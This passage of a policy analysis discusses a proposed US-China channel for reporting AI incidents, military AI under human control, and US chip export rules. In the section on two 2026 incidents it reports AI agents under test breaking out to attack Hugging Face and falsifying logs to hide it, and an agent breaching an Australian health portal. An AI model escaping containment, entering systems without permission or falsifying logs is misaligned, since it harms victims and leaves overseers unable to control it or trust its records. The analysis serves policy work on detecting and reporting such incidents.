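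The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent giving two versions of the agreement in the same interview. The first was that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second was that neither side should launch a *major* military operation without a person involved. The first would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, but the second probably would not. The Chinese version is vaguer than either. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". This proposal concerns AI in general, and Xi had said much the same in Washington two months earlier.

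TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be very difficult, because a missile looks the same in flight whether an officer or a program chose the target. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is "involved", but may be doing little more than pressing a button. The armed forces have a strong reason to make decisions this quickly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He worries that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

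The Shenzhen understanding requires more of the two countries than the Lima statement did, because both armed forces may gain from automating decisions in battle. It has even less backing, but it could be useful if the two militaries wrote down what "major" and "involved" mean. An officer ordered to remove people from a decision could then cite a rule against it.

### What the channel would need

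Governments can warn each other only about AI incidents they know of, and private companies run most of the systems that might cause them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. China may be better prepared because its AI regulations already required some reporting by early 2025.

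The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for reporting incidents. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country by an AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In New York, Bessent proposed reporting incidents that threaten national security. These thresholds would produce very different numbers of messages. Automated break-ins may become common, and reporting all of them could bury the important ones, but with a threshold of serious harm, the warning would come only after the harm had occurred.

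A channel also needs people to read its messages, and Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either at the existing AI safety institutes or at new regulators. A 2024 China Daily article similarly proposed that the two governments discuss departments for detecting AI risks and accidents. Such staff could handle routine notices every day, as the nuclear risk reduction centres do, but Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, thinks that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders. She distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel has to handle both, because the victim may not know at first which one it is facing.

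The last requirement is protection for what the two sides share. Triolo expects this to decide whether the channel survives periods of tension. A full report on how an agent escaped would tell a rival what the agent can do and which defences failed. A useful warning could contain much less:

- when the incident began and whether it is over;
- what kind of computer system the agent attacked;
- technical traces, such as network addresses, that would help the other side find the agent on its own computers;
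- the name of someone who can answer questions.

It could leave out the model's name, the method of escape and the company's security arrangements. Notices of submarine missile tests similarly hide the submarine's position. The traces are the most sensitive item on the list because they may show where a company's computers are, but without them the other side could do little to protect itself.

### Two incidents in 2026 as tests

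In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. Some broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for download. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and that they falsified logs to hide what they had done.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began and four days after the disclosure, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. It did not move to contain them until then. These dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it.

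Suppose Hugging Face had been a Chinese company and the channel had been working. If American law had given OpenAI three days after discovering an incident to tell the US government, and the government had needed one more day to tell China, the warning would have gone out on 24 July, 13 days after the attack began. For most of that time, Chinese officials would have known that something on American computers was attacking the company, but not that it was an accident. A paper published by Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warns that rivals who deeply mistrust each other could easily mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation.

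A duty that begins when the developer finds out would therefore have been too slow. The channel would have worked better if the victim's government could have used it to ask about the attack's source. On 16 July, Beijing could have described the attack and asked whether it came from an American laboratory. Washington could then have asked the few companies with agents that capable, and OpenAI might have checked its systems sooner. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents similarly requires each side to report unidentified objects on its warning screens before it knows what they are.

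The falsified logs could also lead a company to tell its government, in good faith, that its agents were not involved. The government would then pass on a false assurance, which Beijing might later take for a lie. Early messages would need to state how sure the sender is and what evidence the company has checked.

In the other incident, reportedly in June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal holding data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. VOA reports that the Australian government disclosed the breach after the Hugging Face attack became known, but does not say when OpenAI or Australian officials discovered it. Without those dates, it is impossible to tell from this case how long a warning would have taken, but the case is still a test of the choice of threshold and members.

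| Proposed trigger | Attack on Hugging Face | Breach of a health portal, if it had been Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| **An agent enters a system without permission** | Yes | Yes |
| **Serious physical or economic harm** | Doubtful | Doubtful, unless care or payments stopped |
| **A threat to national security** | Arguable, because of the number of agents and their skill | Arguable, because the data belonged to a government |

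Only the broadest trigger clearly covers both incidents. It would have required the United States to tell China that one American company's agents had attacked another American company, and American officials would probably have refused to do that before the news was public. They might accept a duty to report only incidents that cross a border, but that would exclude the Hugging Face attack, the clearer of the two warnings about loss of control.

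A rule limited to harm in the United States or China would not have required a message to China about the Australian breach. Australia would have needed its own arrangement with the United States. American AI agents can enter computers in any country, so a notification line between the United States and China would protect only two of the countries that could be harmed. The Chernobyl convention avoided this problem by requiring a government to notify every country at risk. The United States and China could start by notifying each other, then offer the same notice to other governments.

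### How far the talks should go

American officials mostly want a channel that does not slow their companies down. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", although he also said the technology had some bad elements and needed watching. Bessent argues that keeping the American lead is a safety measure because it is the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This is a serious argument for keeping the lead, but it is less persuasive against limits that apply to both sides, since a defender also gains if the attacker's models improve more slowly.

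Beijing's public language is more cautious. Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* contrasts Trump's emphasis on leadership with Xi's on developing AI "for good" and under human control. But Xi has resisted calls from parts of the American technology industry to slow down, according to ABP Live. Beijing can easily see a limit as a trap, because the country proposing it has more advanced chips and better models and is already trying to stop China from catching up. A ceiling on new training runs would preserve the American lead, and inspectors might expose where China gets its chips. The Soviet Union had similar suspicions of the Baruch Plan. China's suspicions would be easier to answer if Washington offered something it would otherwise keep, but Greer called advanced chips the "crown jewels" of American technology and said they were not part of the September talks.

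Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the limit of what the two countries can agree on. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder for both. He still thinks dialogue could build confidence and help each government understand the risks.

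Others think this is far too little. The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and does not think it can wait until 2027. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of systems a thousand times more capable than themselves. If that danger is near, a line for reporting accidents will not prevent people from losing control. A joint pause might, but it would need checks that neither government has begun to negotiate.

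MacCarthy and Schonander object to comparing the US-China dialogue with arms control. They want it to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, with no negotiated commitments. It would cover cybersecurity, unreliable systems and AI's potential to help people make weapons, but not export controls, open models or access to American models. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University similarly thinks the realistic first step is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

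This approach lets officials begin without settling who is ahead or who must give something up, questions that quickly took over the meeting in Geneva. But it leaves no room for an incident channel, because the two governments would have to negotiate a threshold and a deadline for reports, even if neither called the result arms control. Keeping chips off the agenda also suits the United States better than China, which has treated American chip restrictions as part of the subject from the start.

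### Chip controls in the week of Shenzhen

On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the US Commerce Department issued new rules on the remote use of American chips (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Washington already banned sales of the most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, including in Malaysia. The new rules were due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

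Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of them:

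12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

That many chips, running at 40% of their maximum speed, would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations. A Chinese company could still rent enough computing power for small projects but could hardly train a leading model at one site. The rule also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

Suppliers must keep records of how foreign data centres check who their customers are and whether Chinese companies own them. An agreement to limit computing power would need much the same information. The United States is collecting it without China's consent and to hold China back, which may make Beijing less willing to provide such records under an agreement.

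The same officials are running both policies. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm WilmerHale, quotes the Commerce Department as saying the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent heads the Treasury and leads the talks in which the incident channel took shape. He sees no contradiction, and told CNBC that the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with competition.

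Xi met Trump anyway, whereas in 2022 Beijing had cut off military talks over a visit to Taiwan. Its willingness to keep talking in November suggests that it wanted something from the relationship, possibly AI safety but more likely trade. The suspension of several Chinese trade measures, including export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, expires on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German investors' article. China has also announced export controls on some robots and their software from 29 December, and restrictions on selected AI products may follow.

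Trump has said that Xi plans to attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December and that the two will meet there, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The German article, citing the *South China Morning Post*, lists AI regulation, trade and Taiwan among the subjects. Without limiting anyone's AI, the two leaders could make the September agreement more useful by naming the offices at each end of the channel and publishing a definition of an incident.
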